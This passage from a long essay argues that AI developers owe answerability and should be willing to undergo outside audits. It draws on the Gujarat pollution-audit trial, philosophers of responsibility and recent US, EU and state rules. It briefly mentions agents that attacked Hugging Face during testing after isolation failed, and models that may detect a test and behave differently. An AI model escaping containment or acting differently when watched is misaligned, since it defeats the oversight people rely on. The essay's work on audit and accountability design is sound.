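Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

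The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Those plants were also the most likely to be punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings below one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little to happen if an honest auditor reported it.

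Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effect of each one. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped in the new system just as the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, and call both figures tentative. The results could also fade after two years if plants or auditors learned to bribe the engineers.

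### Who chooses and pays an AI auditor

The six companies that promised the White House they would use external auditors will each hire their own, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that a developer pays for from those it only agrees to. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer's goodwill for access and may face limits on what it can publish. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent ones, a definition that would exclude some organisations usually called third-party.

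None of this shows that AI evaluators falsify results. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, competing on price to produce a document that nobody expected to be accurate. AI evaluation has a few well-known organisations that would lose a great deal if caught lying. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better reasons to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without a regulator.

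The parts of the Gujarat system would transfer to AI with varying difficulty.

Random assignment needs several auditors who can do the same job. An evaluator might spend weeks learning how a company works, and a new draw every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing. Even with only three qualified organisations, a random draw would have some value, because the developer couldn't replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. But the developer would have to accept whoever was drawn, which no voluntary arrangement can guarantee.

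Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and someone else could set the fees and hire the evaluators. This would remove the worry that developers are paying for favorable findings, but evaluators would still depend on them for access to models and staff.

Back-checks might even be easier for some AI tests than for pollution, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's waste water changes from day to day. A second team could run the same prompts on the same weights. University groups that could never staff a full audit might be able to repeat 20% of one. Judgements are harder to check, such as METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because no instrument can measure them again. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science in general. *The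 AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and aviation as models but warns that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than they do in those fields.

A fund can pay auditors for accuracy only if it knows the right answers. Auditing games, in which teams look for flaws planted in a system, could supply some of those answers. The fund could then give more work to teams that find more of the planted flaws and raise fewer false alarms, though a team might get better at the games without getting better at audits.

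A regulator that can penalize companies is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. The plants that cleaned up were the ones that risked losing their electricity. Even if AI auditors were perfectly honest, developers would face few penalties for a bad report. The Belfer Center study includes only one binding action, which suggests that governments rarely add penalties.

Researchers also could not repeat the experiment on leading AI developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose they assigned three of six companies at random to a new audit system, and all three then behaved better than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the system had no effect. Even this result, the best the experiment could produce, would barely meet the usual standard of evidence. Researchers could get stronger evidence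 by randomising something more numerous, such as which test results a second team repeats.

### What the three designs can detect

| | Belfer Center | *Null Compliance* | Duflo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Count of public records | Survey of employers' websites | Randomised trial |
| Sample | 211 adverse findings | 391 employers | 473 plants |
| Comparison group | None | None | Plants under the old system |
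| Independent measurement of the product | No | No | Yes |
| Largest unknown | Private or uncredited fixes | Which employers the law covers | Whether the result holds in other industries |

The trial is by far the strongest evidence that audits can cause companies to behave better, but it is the weakest evidence about AI in particular. A count of public records covers AI developers, but it can't show what they would have done without the evaluations. If a developer adds a safeguard after an outside report, there is no identical developer without a report to compare it with.

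The trial compared two kinds of audit and found that plants polluted more under bad audits than under good ones, which is useful to anyone designing an audit system for AI. All the plants were supposed to submit an audit, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have polluted without one.

### False assurance

An audit can do harm through *false assurance*, making people more confident than the evidence justifies. In the bioweapon case, a government might read that outsiders had tested the model and found nothing, and decide not to pay for better screening of DNA orders. If the test was poor, the public would be less safe than if nobody had run it.

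The Gujarat experiment is the most relevant of the three studies because engineers' readings showed that auditors often reported plants as legal when they weren't. This happened despite certificates, mandatory rotation and the threat of losing their licences. Similar rules for AI auditors could look convincing and achieve as little.

But a false report creates false assurance only if somebody believes it, and in Gujarat hardly anyone did. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry even went to court to abolish them because the regulator wasn't following up on them. The experiment therefore measures false reports very well but provides little evidence about misplaced trust.

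The New York evidence is less direct. If employers publish good audits and withhold bad ones, a job seeker who reads the published ones will think the tools are fairer than they are, even if every auditor was honest. The comptroller's review also shows that an official check can miss most of the problems it could have found. Neither the survey nor the review measured what applicants believed. Since trained students struggled to find the audits, few applicants can have read them.

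The Belfer Center study follows what happened after evaluators found a problem, so it is least informative about false assurance, which comes from evaluations that found none. To estimate how often such evaluations mislead people, researchers would need to retest models that had passed, using better methods.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the field, argues that evaluations reverse the burden of proof because companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. It quotes AISI's warning that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The criticism is fair if a company or government treats a clean result as permission. It is weaker if the developer would have released the model anyway, because even a limited test can only add information. AISI's warning helps careful readers, but people who see only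 that the institute tested a model before launch will probably assume the model passed.

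## The argument that release requires willingness to be audited

Audits of the most capable models are mostly voluntary, they miss things, and developers often don't respond publicly to what auditors find, so a developer could reasonably ask why it should agree to one. The moral reason is that a company that puts other people at risk owes them an explanation, and they can't rely on an explanation that nobody outside the company is allowed to check.

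### Explanation, blame and compensation

People who call a developer "responsible" for a model may mean that it must explain itself, that it deserves blame, or that it must pay for damage. These often go together, but they don't have to. A surgeon who operates for good reasons and makes no mistake still owes the family an explanation if the patient dies, though she deserves no blame. In many places, the owner of a dog that bites a stranger has to pay even if nobody could have expected the bite. A developer that hides a bad test result deserves blame even if, by luck, the model causes no damage to pay for.

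*Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions to the people they affect, and to respond to what those people find. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argues that a full theory of moral responsibility has to keep these three conceptions apart. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. If an engineer cuts a safety test short, outsiders can't tell until she gives her reasons whether she is careless by nature, reasoned badly about which test mattered, or doesn't care who gets hurt.

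Writers on computing often use "accountability" to mean something closer to Shoemaker's answerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. It lists the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum among those who have tried to return attention to answering for one's actions.

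The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability in a way that suits audits. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains, he treats it as a relation between an actor and a *forum*. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. Any such arrangement has to settle who answers to whom, for what, and under which circumstances.

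A company that releases a model is answerable for that decision, given the evidence it had, to the people it exposes to risk. Most of those people could not interpret a training log, so an auditor examines the evidence on their behalf. The company has to answer before release, and again when somebody finds something new. Voluntary audits fall short of Bovens's definition of accountability because nobody can enforce them, so for now the public depends on developers being willing to be audited.

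### From risk to audit

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever exposes other people to a serious risk owes them an account of why the risk is justified.
2. A developer owes this account even if nobody can read its model, because the developer chose the method that produced the model and the moment to release it.
3. The developer can give an account of how it made and tested the model, even if it can't explain how the model works.
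4. A developer that lets nobody check its account hasn't given the account it owes.
5. So a developer that is unwilling to be audited should not release the model.

The wording and the conclusion are the author's own, but other writers have defended most of the premises.

People impose small risks on one another all the time. A driver doesn't owe every pedestrian a written justification, partly because most pedestrians also travel by car, and partly because driving tests and vehicle inspections already check drivers on their behalf. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon differs in both respects, because its possible victims include people who never used it and no inspector has to approve it. Cooper and colleagues include people whom a system puts at heightened risk among those who may demand an explanation, so nobody has to be injured first.

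*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that using a system nobody can interpret, when one that people can interpret and govern was available, is itself a design decision. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) lists other such decisions, including the choice of learning algorithm and training data, when the developer considers the system ready for release, and which tests it uses to determine that. The developer of the bioweapon model could have removed more papers from the training data or waited three months for a better test. It may have had good reasons for doing neither, and those reasons are part of the explanation it owes.

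Bryson observes that auditors examining a company look for records and witnesses that show whether people followed the proper procedures. They never try to explain what happened in employees' brains. In InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026), she applies the same idea to the audits that European law requires. Auditors can ask whether the company followed best practice, what it tested, and how it knew that the system was ready, although nobody will audit each neuron of a network.

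The comparison with employees is helpful but incomplete. Auditors who see that a bank's staff followed procedure also know a lot about how people behave, including that most of them fear prison. Nobody has comparable experience of a new model, so a careful process is weaker evidence of how the model will behave. Bryson concludes that society doesn't need to check exactly how a learning algorithm works, any more than it needs to understand the physics of torque to regulate cycling. That standard is too lax for a model that may detect a test and behave differently. A developer can show that it ran 500 alignment tests, but a full account would also have to explain why it believes the model didn't detect that it was being tested.

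Bryson has also stated a much stricter rule, telling InfoQ that a company that can't tell whether its system's outputs are acceptable had better not deliver the product. Read literally, this would rule out every large language model, since nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of what one might write. A more workable reading is that the company must know enough about the outputs for the use it intends. A developer might know enough to offer a model as a writing aid but far too little to connect it to a laboratory's equipment.

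A developer could publish a long and sincere explanation and still refuse to let anyone verify it. Kroll and colleagues explain that however much an organisation discloses about its rules, people can still wonder whether it followed them. For example, readers of Anthropic's public documents had no way to know that its bioweapon filters weren't running on contractors' conversations.

The conclusion also depends on the principle that people shouldn't take on an obligation they have already decided not to meet. Someone who borrows money with no intention of repaying it wrongs the lender by taking the loan, even if the lender never asks for the money back. Similarly, a developer that has decided to let nobody check its account does wrong by releasing the model, even if the model proves harmless.

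The argument also applies to models that have not been released, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while still in testing. If a company's internal use of a model puts outsiders at serious risk, the same premises imply that the company should be willing to have that use audited.

### How nobody ends up answering

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. She and her co-authors revisited these barriers for machine learning in the 2022 paper. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies them to a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. Everyone involved could point to somebody else's contribution. The manufacturer had relied on software and left out the hardware locks that prevented such overdoses on earlier models. Operators had become used to cryptic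 error messages and often carried on after them.

Nissenbaum calls this the problem of *many hands*. It is worse for a large model, because one team chooses the training data, another trains the model to refuse harmful requests, contractors write the test questions, a committee reads a summary, and a customer later adds web search. If the model then helps a murderer make a bioweapon, each of them can truthfully say that the harm also depended on the others.

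Bryson would make the company answerable for the system. She rejects the idea that each programmer has a personal duty for it, like a licensed doctor's duty to a patient, because individual faults don't correspond to individual programmers. An employee who notices a problem may have a moral obligation to report it, but the obligations for the product belong to the whole company. This suits an audit because the auditor can ask the company for one account and leave it to find out which teams know what.

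The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Developers of language models do this when they post a notice that the model "can make mistakes". The notice is true, but it doesn't explain why the developer thought the mistakes were rare or mild enough to release the model.

People can also blame the computer. The sentence "the agents attacked Hugging Face" is accurate, but it leaves out the people who set up the test and the isolation that failed. Bryson argues that no one could hold an AI system accountable, because law works mainly by deterring people, and no court penalty would matter to a machine. A programmer can write "Don't put me in jail!" into the software without giving it anything like a person's dread of losing years of life and the respect of others. She calls an AI system that took the blame "the ultimate shell company", after the firms that people set up to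 fail in their place. In her view, the person who decides to let a system operate autonomously should face the fine or prison.

In a related warning, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Legal personhood would give a developer someone else to blame, but it wouldn't have to remove anyone's duties, since an employer can answer for an accident alongside the employee who caused it. Even if a court one day recognised a model as a person, the developer would still have decided to release it.

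Nissenbaum's last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which companies own and profit from software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms users click to accept. However far the law should allow this, such terms can't determine what a developer morally owes to people who never accepted them.

### Whether anyone controls a learning system enough to answer for it

The best-known philosophical objection comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the idea that people can be responsible only for what they control, which means they have to know the relevant facts and be free to choose what to do. If a candle burns a house down, its owner is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

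Machines that learn don't fit either case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The building's owner ran the lift as instructed. The manufacturer built it correctly but couldn't have predicted what it would do, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Learning by trial and error also made some errors inevitable. Matthias concludes that holding either the owner or the manufacturer responsible would be unjust. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

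The objection has force against blame for a particular event. If a model gives one disastrous answer that no reasonable test would have revealed, nobody may deserve blame for that answer. But that doesn't mean nobody should explain why the model was released. Matthias himself begins by separating two senses of responsibility: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and being a proper target of reactions such as resentment. A manufacturer that can't predict how its lift will behave can still explain why it thought the lift was fit to sell.

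In a footnote, Matthias almost concedes this. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual doesn't properly describe the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that a safer system might not have existed. Responsibility for selling is the main point when deciding whether to release a system. An auditor can also examine the claim that there was no safer alternative. That claim is plausible for a Mars rover, which has to steer itself because radio signals take so long to arrive. It is less plausible for a chatbot, because the company can usually delay the launch by a few months.

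Matthias also argues that statistics don't help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is fair in the case of the executive on the 34th floor, whose wait nobody could have predicted. But a developer that expects about ten harmful answers a day knows enough to be asked why ten is acceptable, even if it doesn't know which answers they will be. Bryson makes a similar observation about machines whose behaviour is partly random, and notes that courts already deal with such probabilities in medicine.

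Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also objects to arguments from unpredictability, writing that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they have to meet a standard of practice and may face punishment if they don't. Kroll describes deploying inadequate technology as malpractice. He argues that anyone who deploys a system has already judged it fit for some purpose, and can therefore explain why.

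Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's active readiness to prevent harm. An audit can't supply a culprit when there isn't one, so that part of the objection survives. But an audit can reduce the gap in public accountability, because it requires somebody at the company to give reasons to outsiders. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction too. When The Irish Times (2023) interviewed him almost twenty years after he described the gap, he said that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

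### Trade secrets and security

Even a developer that accepts it should answer for its model may object to an audit because of two real drawbacks. Auditors would learn its trade secrets, and thieves could steal the model through the auditors.

Kroll and colleagues reply that outsiders can hold an organisation accountable without seeing everything. Courts regularly reach verdicts while restricting the disclosure of classified information, sealing the records of young offenders and excluding evidence that the police obtained illegally. An auditor can likewise read a secret document and publish only a conclusion, so a developer can agree to an audit without agreeing to publish its training methods.

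Cryptography can sometimes reduce how much even the auditor has to take on trust. Kroll and colleagues suggest using *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. Suppose a developer has a confidential rule that it won't release the bioweapon model if more than one novice in ten completes a certain laboratory step with its help. Before the tests, the developer adds a long random number to the text of the rule, runs both through a hash function, and publishes the resulting string. Nobody can recover the rule from the string, and the random number stops outsiders from finding it by hashing likely rules. After the tests, the developer gives the auditor the rule and the number. If they produce the same string, the rule hasn't changed since the string was published. The auditor also has to make sure the developer didn't publish strings for several different rules, planning to reveal only the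 convenient one.

These techniques establish what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation consistently applied the rules it announced. Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, where a losing applicant can't tell whether the draw was honest. Publishing the program wouldn't settle this, because a program that draws random numbers gives a different result each time.

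Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can apply a bad rule consistently. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, responds that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent it. The same problem arises in assessing the danger from a language model. A commitment can show that the developer stuck to its limit of one novice in ten, but somebody still has to ask whether that limit was too high and whether the novices resembled real attackers.

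The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees what, but a poor reason to refuse an audit altogether. Outsiders should also be suspicious if a developer keeps secret the evidence its safety claim depends on, since it could have made a weaker claim that it was prepared to support.

### Small developers and open models

An audit that a large company can easily afford could bankrupt a start-up. The largest companies might therefore welcome a rule requiring every developer to be audited, as a way to keep out competitors.

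Under this argument, developers that impose smaller risks face smaller demands. A two-person company whose model sorts a bakery's emails needs no outside audit because it exposes nobody to serious danger. A company of the same size would need one if its model could design pathogens, since the developer's small size doesn't make the possible victims any safer. The cost of that audit is a reason for somebody else to help pay, perhaps through a central fund like the one that paid the auditors in Gujarat.

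Requiring only willingness also helps small developers. There are few qualified auditors, and they are likely to spend their time on the best-known models. A start-up that publicly offers reasonable access has met the requirement, even if no auditor has time to accept. Some developers would abuse this by making offers on terms that no auditor could accept, so the terms should be public too.

Many start-ups build on a model that another company trained, which brings back the problem of many hands. Bryson compares this with the car industry. If a car has a design defect, customers can sue the manufacturer, which has to investigate even if a supplier caused the fault. Whether the manufacturer can recover the money depends on its contract and on whether the supplier is solvent. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot should likewise answer for the chatbot. But it can't explain how the underlying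 model was trained unless the model's developer tells it, so a developer that refuses to explain its model can leave many other companies unable to account for their products.

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, so researchers can inspect, fine-tune and attack it without asking permission, and can publish whatever they find. Developers of these models might argue, with some justification, that they have already allowed the deepest possible audit. But the weights don't reveal the training data, the developer's unpublished test results or its reasons for releasing the model. And once people have copies, the developer can't take the model back or force them to install a fix. An audit that finds a serious problem a week after release may be too late to help much, so open-weight developers have an especially strong reason to allow one beforehand.

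### Audits that make unsafe products look safe

Some critics fear that a developer could use an audit as advertising, a practice called "audit-washing." The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that the audit industry needs a shared understanding of what audits are for and how to conduct them. Without one, a company could buy a superficial check and describe it in the same words as a thorough one.

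This is a serious objection to some audits, and to any rule that treats all audits as equally good. It is a weaker objection to the argument here, under which the developer gains nothing to advertise. A developer that agrees to an audit has met a condition for releasing its model, much as a driver who agrees to a breath test has met a condition for using the road but has not proved any skill at driving.

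False assurance remains a practical danger because readers don't always notice the difference. Developers could reduce it by quoting the auditor's conclusion only with its limits.

### Who has to prove what

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluations leave outsiders to prove danger. It argues that developers should instead have to prove beyond doubt that their research won't kill everyone before they continue it, because leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it.

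The objection accurately describes much current practice, but it conflates the burden of producing evidence with the burden of persuasion, which lawyers treat separately. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The argument for willingness puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, which has to explain why the risk is justified and let others check. Outsiders can ask for this without first finding a problem. To that extent, the argument supports the critics.

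The argument doesn't settle who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. In drug regulation the company loses, because a new drug stays off the market unless the company's trials show that it is safe and effective. A critic could consistently accept all four premises and add that doubts about a model should also count against its developer.

The difficulty is deciding how much proof to demand. Drug trials don't establish that a drug is harmless, since even a trial without a death can't rule out a small risk, and regulators weigh that risk against the benefits. Proof beyond doubt would be a far higher standard. No method of testing or inspecting a large language model comes near it, so demanding it would amount to banning such models. A ban could be right if the risk of extinction is high enough, but it needs a separate argument about the size of the risk. The case for audits doesn't depend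 on the outcome of that argument, because people who want a ban and people who think the danger is slight can both ask a developer for its evidence.

### Why a developer must be willing but need not pass

Requiring developers to pass an audit would be stricter than requiring them to be willing to undergo one, but it would depend on agreement about what counts as passing, which doesn't yet exist for the most capable models. It would also give too much weight to an unreliable test.

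Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers want to release 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and that an audit catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Requiring every model to pass the audit before release would keep 12 dangerous models off the market, which is a large benefit. But it would also block eight sound models, and eight of the 80 certified models would be dangerous.

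The value of the certificate depends heavily on how many dangerous models the audit catches:

| Dangerous models the audit catches | Share of passed models that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| No audit | 20% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.4% |

The weaker audits are, the less anyone should trust a pass, and the more the case for release depends on the developer. If audits caught 95% of dangerous models, a developer could reasonably offer a pass as most of its justification for a release. If they catch only 20%, a pass hardly changes the odds that a model is dangerous, and the developer has to provide nearly all of the justification. It has to explain why it believes the model is sound, why the benefits are worth the remaining risk, and what it will do if it is wrong. The auditor can't answer for those judgements because it didn't make them.

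A developer whose model fails may still have a good reply, since eight of the 20 failed models in this example are sound. Answerability requires it to give that reply in public, or to fix the problem and say so. It can't let auditors in and then ignore them, as developers may have done with many of the adverse findings that the Belfer Center counted. Some findings would make a release wrong however the developer replied. If an audit showed that the bioweapon model reliably guides novices through every step, the developer should withhold it simply because it would probably get people killed.

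A developer willing to be audited should also give the auditor access to whatever its own claim depends on, which may mean the model's weights and not just a chat window, and let the auditor publish an unwelcome conclusion. By that standard, Anthropic was not fully willing when it had the right to veto METR's October review, even though it didn't use that right. Turning down one auditor is less serious if another gets equivalent access.

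Willingness to be audited also includes preparing for the audit. Kroll and colleagues stress that engineers can build much better oversight tools into a system from the start than anyone can add later, and that an overseer may be unable to verify a property that the designers never made verifiable. A developer that keeps few logs gives auditors little to check, even if it lets them look at anything they like.

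A developer's willingness to be audited matters, even though audits are limited, because auditors can check the company's records as well as test its models. A company that expects an outsider to read its records can be led to examine them more closely itself, as Anthropic did when it prepared files for METR. An audit also preserves evidence of what the developer knew on the day of release. If the bioweapon model later helps somebody build a weapon, investigators could learn from the file whether the company had seen the warning signs and what reasons it gave for going ahead.

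## What laws and agreements require, and whether a passed audit should limit liability

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but the audits don't have to start until January 2028. The most detailed scheme, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. The rules already in effect are mostly requirements to publish information or voluntary commitments by developers.

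| Rule | Main demand | Status | Who chooses the auditor | What the developer must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force | No audit required | Safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access for the government | Voluntary | The government does the testing | Nothing | None |
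| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Developer | A summary, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Outside audit | Voluntary | Developer | Nothing | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Audit results | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
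| FRONTIER Act | Yearly outside audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Bill, sent to committee in July 2026 | Developer | Summary and redacted report | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, otherwise $1 million |

None of these rules makes a model's release depend on passing an audit.

### Disclosure and early access

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The developer must state in the report how far it used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, government bodies can check their claims, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules later. New York's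 amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but officials first have to find out about the violation. They probably wouldn't have learned from a published framework that a bioweapon filter was off for contractors.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order of 2 June encourages developers to give the federal government access to models 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft had asked for 90. The order also forbids federal agencies to require a licence or clearance for AI products. A classified set of benchmarks will help the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

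Thirty days is enough for automated tests, but full expert red-teaming would leave the developer little time to fix whatever the testers found.

A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to an Energy Department programme for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the executive order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the blueprint for proposing a pre-release test that couldn't block a release. Requiring developers to submit a model for testing is much weaker than requiring the model to pass, but it would still stop them from keeping testers out altogether.

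### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules come closer than any others in effect to requiring an outside evaluation before release. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one accepted way to do so. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves, before putting it on the European market.

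The promise has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Because so few qualified evaluators exist, this exception could excuse many developers.

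A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the Act by some other means. The European Commission can fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, which is hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

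1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether these measures will later become law.

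In December the companies added dates, according to Stan. By the end of the month, each will hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. A company may therefore hire an auditor before setting the standards it will be audited against. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be checking its own work.

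The accord wouldn't prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications, but she is right about the gap. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a small consultancy that already gets most of its income from that company.

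### Three states, one of which requires audits

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits Illinois, Virginia and California. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit.

The Illinois law applies to developers of the most capable models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum fine is $3 million, which is less than 0.6% of the previous year's revenue for any company that must have an audit.

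Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. The shift is substantive because an auditor can find a broken promise that the developer hasn't admitted. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the safety framework it wrote for itself, which may be undemanding.

Virginia's HB 797 requires a state commission to study how to license auditors, so that legislators can consider a bill in early 2027. California passed two laws. SB 813 brings together working groups to set standards for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check developers' safety work. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. The ban could stop frauds from selling worthless certificates, but depending on how California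 defines an audit, it could also cover a university group that tests a model without being asked.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill has sponsors from both parties. It went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sets heavier duties for companies that spend more on AI. The largest developers would have to undergo both kinds of review in this table:

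| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Question for the auditor | Does the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the company's other safeguards good enough? |
| Who can do the work | A competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | A licensed independent verification organisation |
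| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

The second kind of review fixes the main weakness of the Illinois law, because a company couldn't pass just by following a weak framework. The assessors would also look at risks from models that the company uses only internally.

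But the bill's test for acceptable mitigation is lenient. The mitigation only has to be enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer could halve the risk with a $5 million filter and chose not to. Under the bill, safety specialists would also have to estimate a product's benefits, which most of them have never had to do. The Commerce Department could set stricter rules for assessments, though it would have to reconcile them with this definition.

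After an unfavourable assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it plans to respond. The assessor would then have a week to give the developer and the government its opinion on whether the plan is adequate. This would solve the main problem the Belfer Center raised, that nobody outside a company knows whether it acted on a finding. The government could also order a repeat assessment to check the first one, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. If new information made an earlier favourable finding wrong, the assessor would have to report that within a week.

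The bill sets fines for refusing an assessment, blocking access or failing to reply, but no specific fine for failing to carry out a recommendation. Regulations could make some fixes compulsory. Otherwise the government's main power would be an emergency order. If an assessor decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

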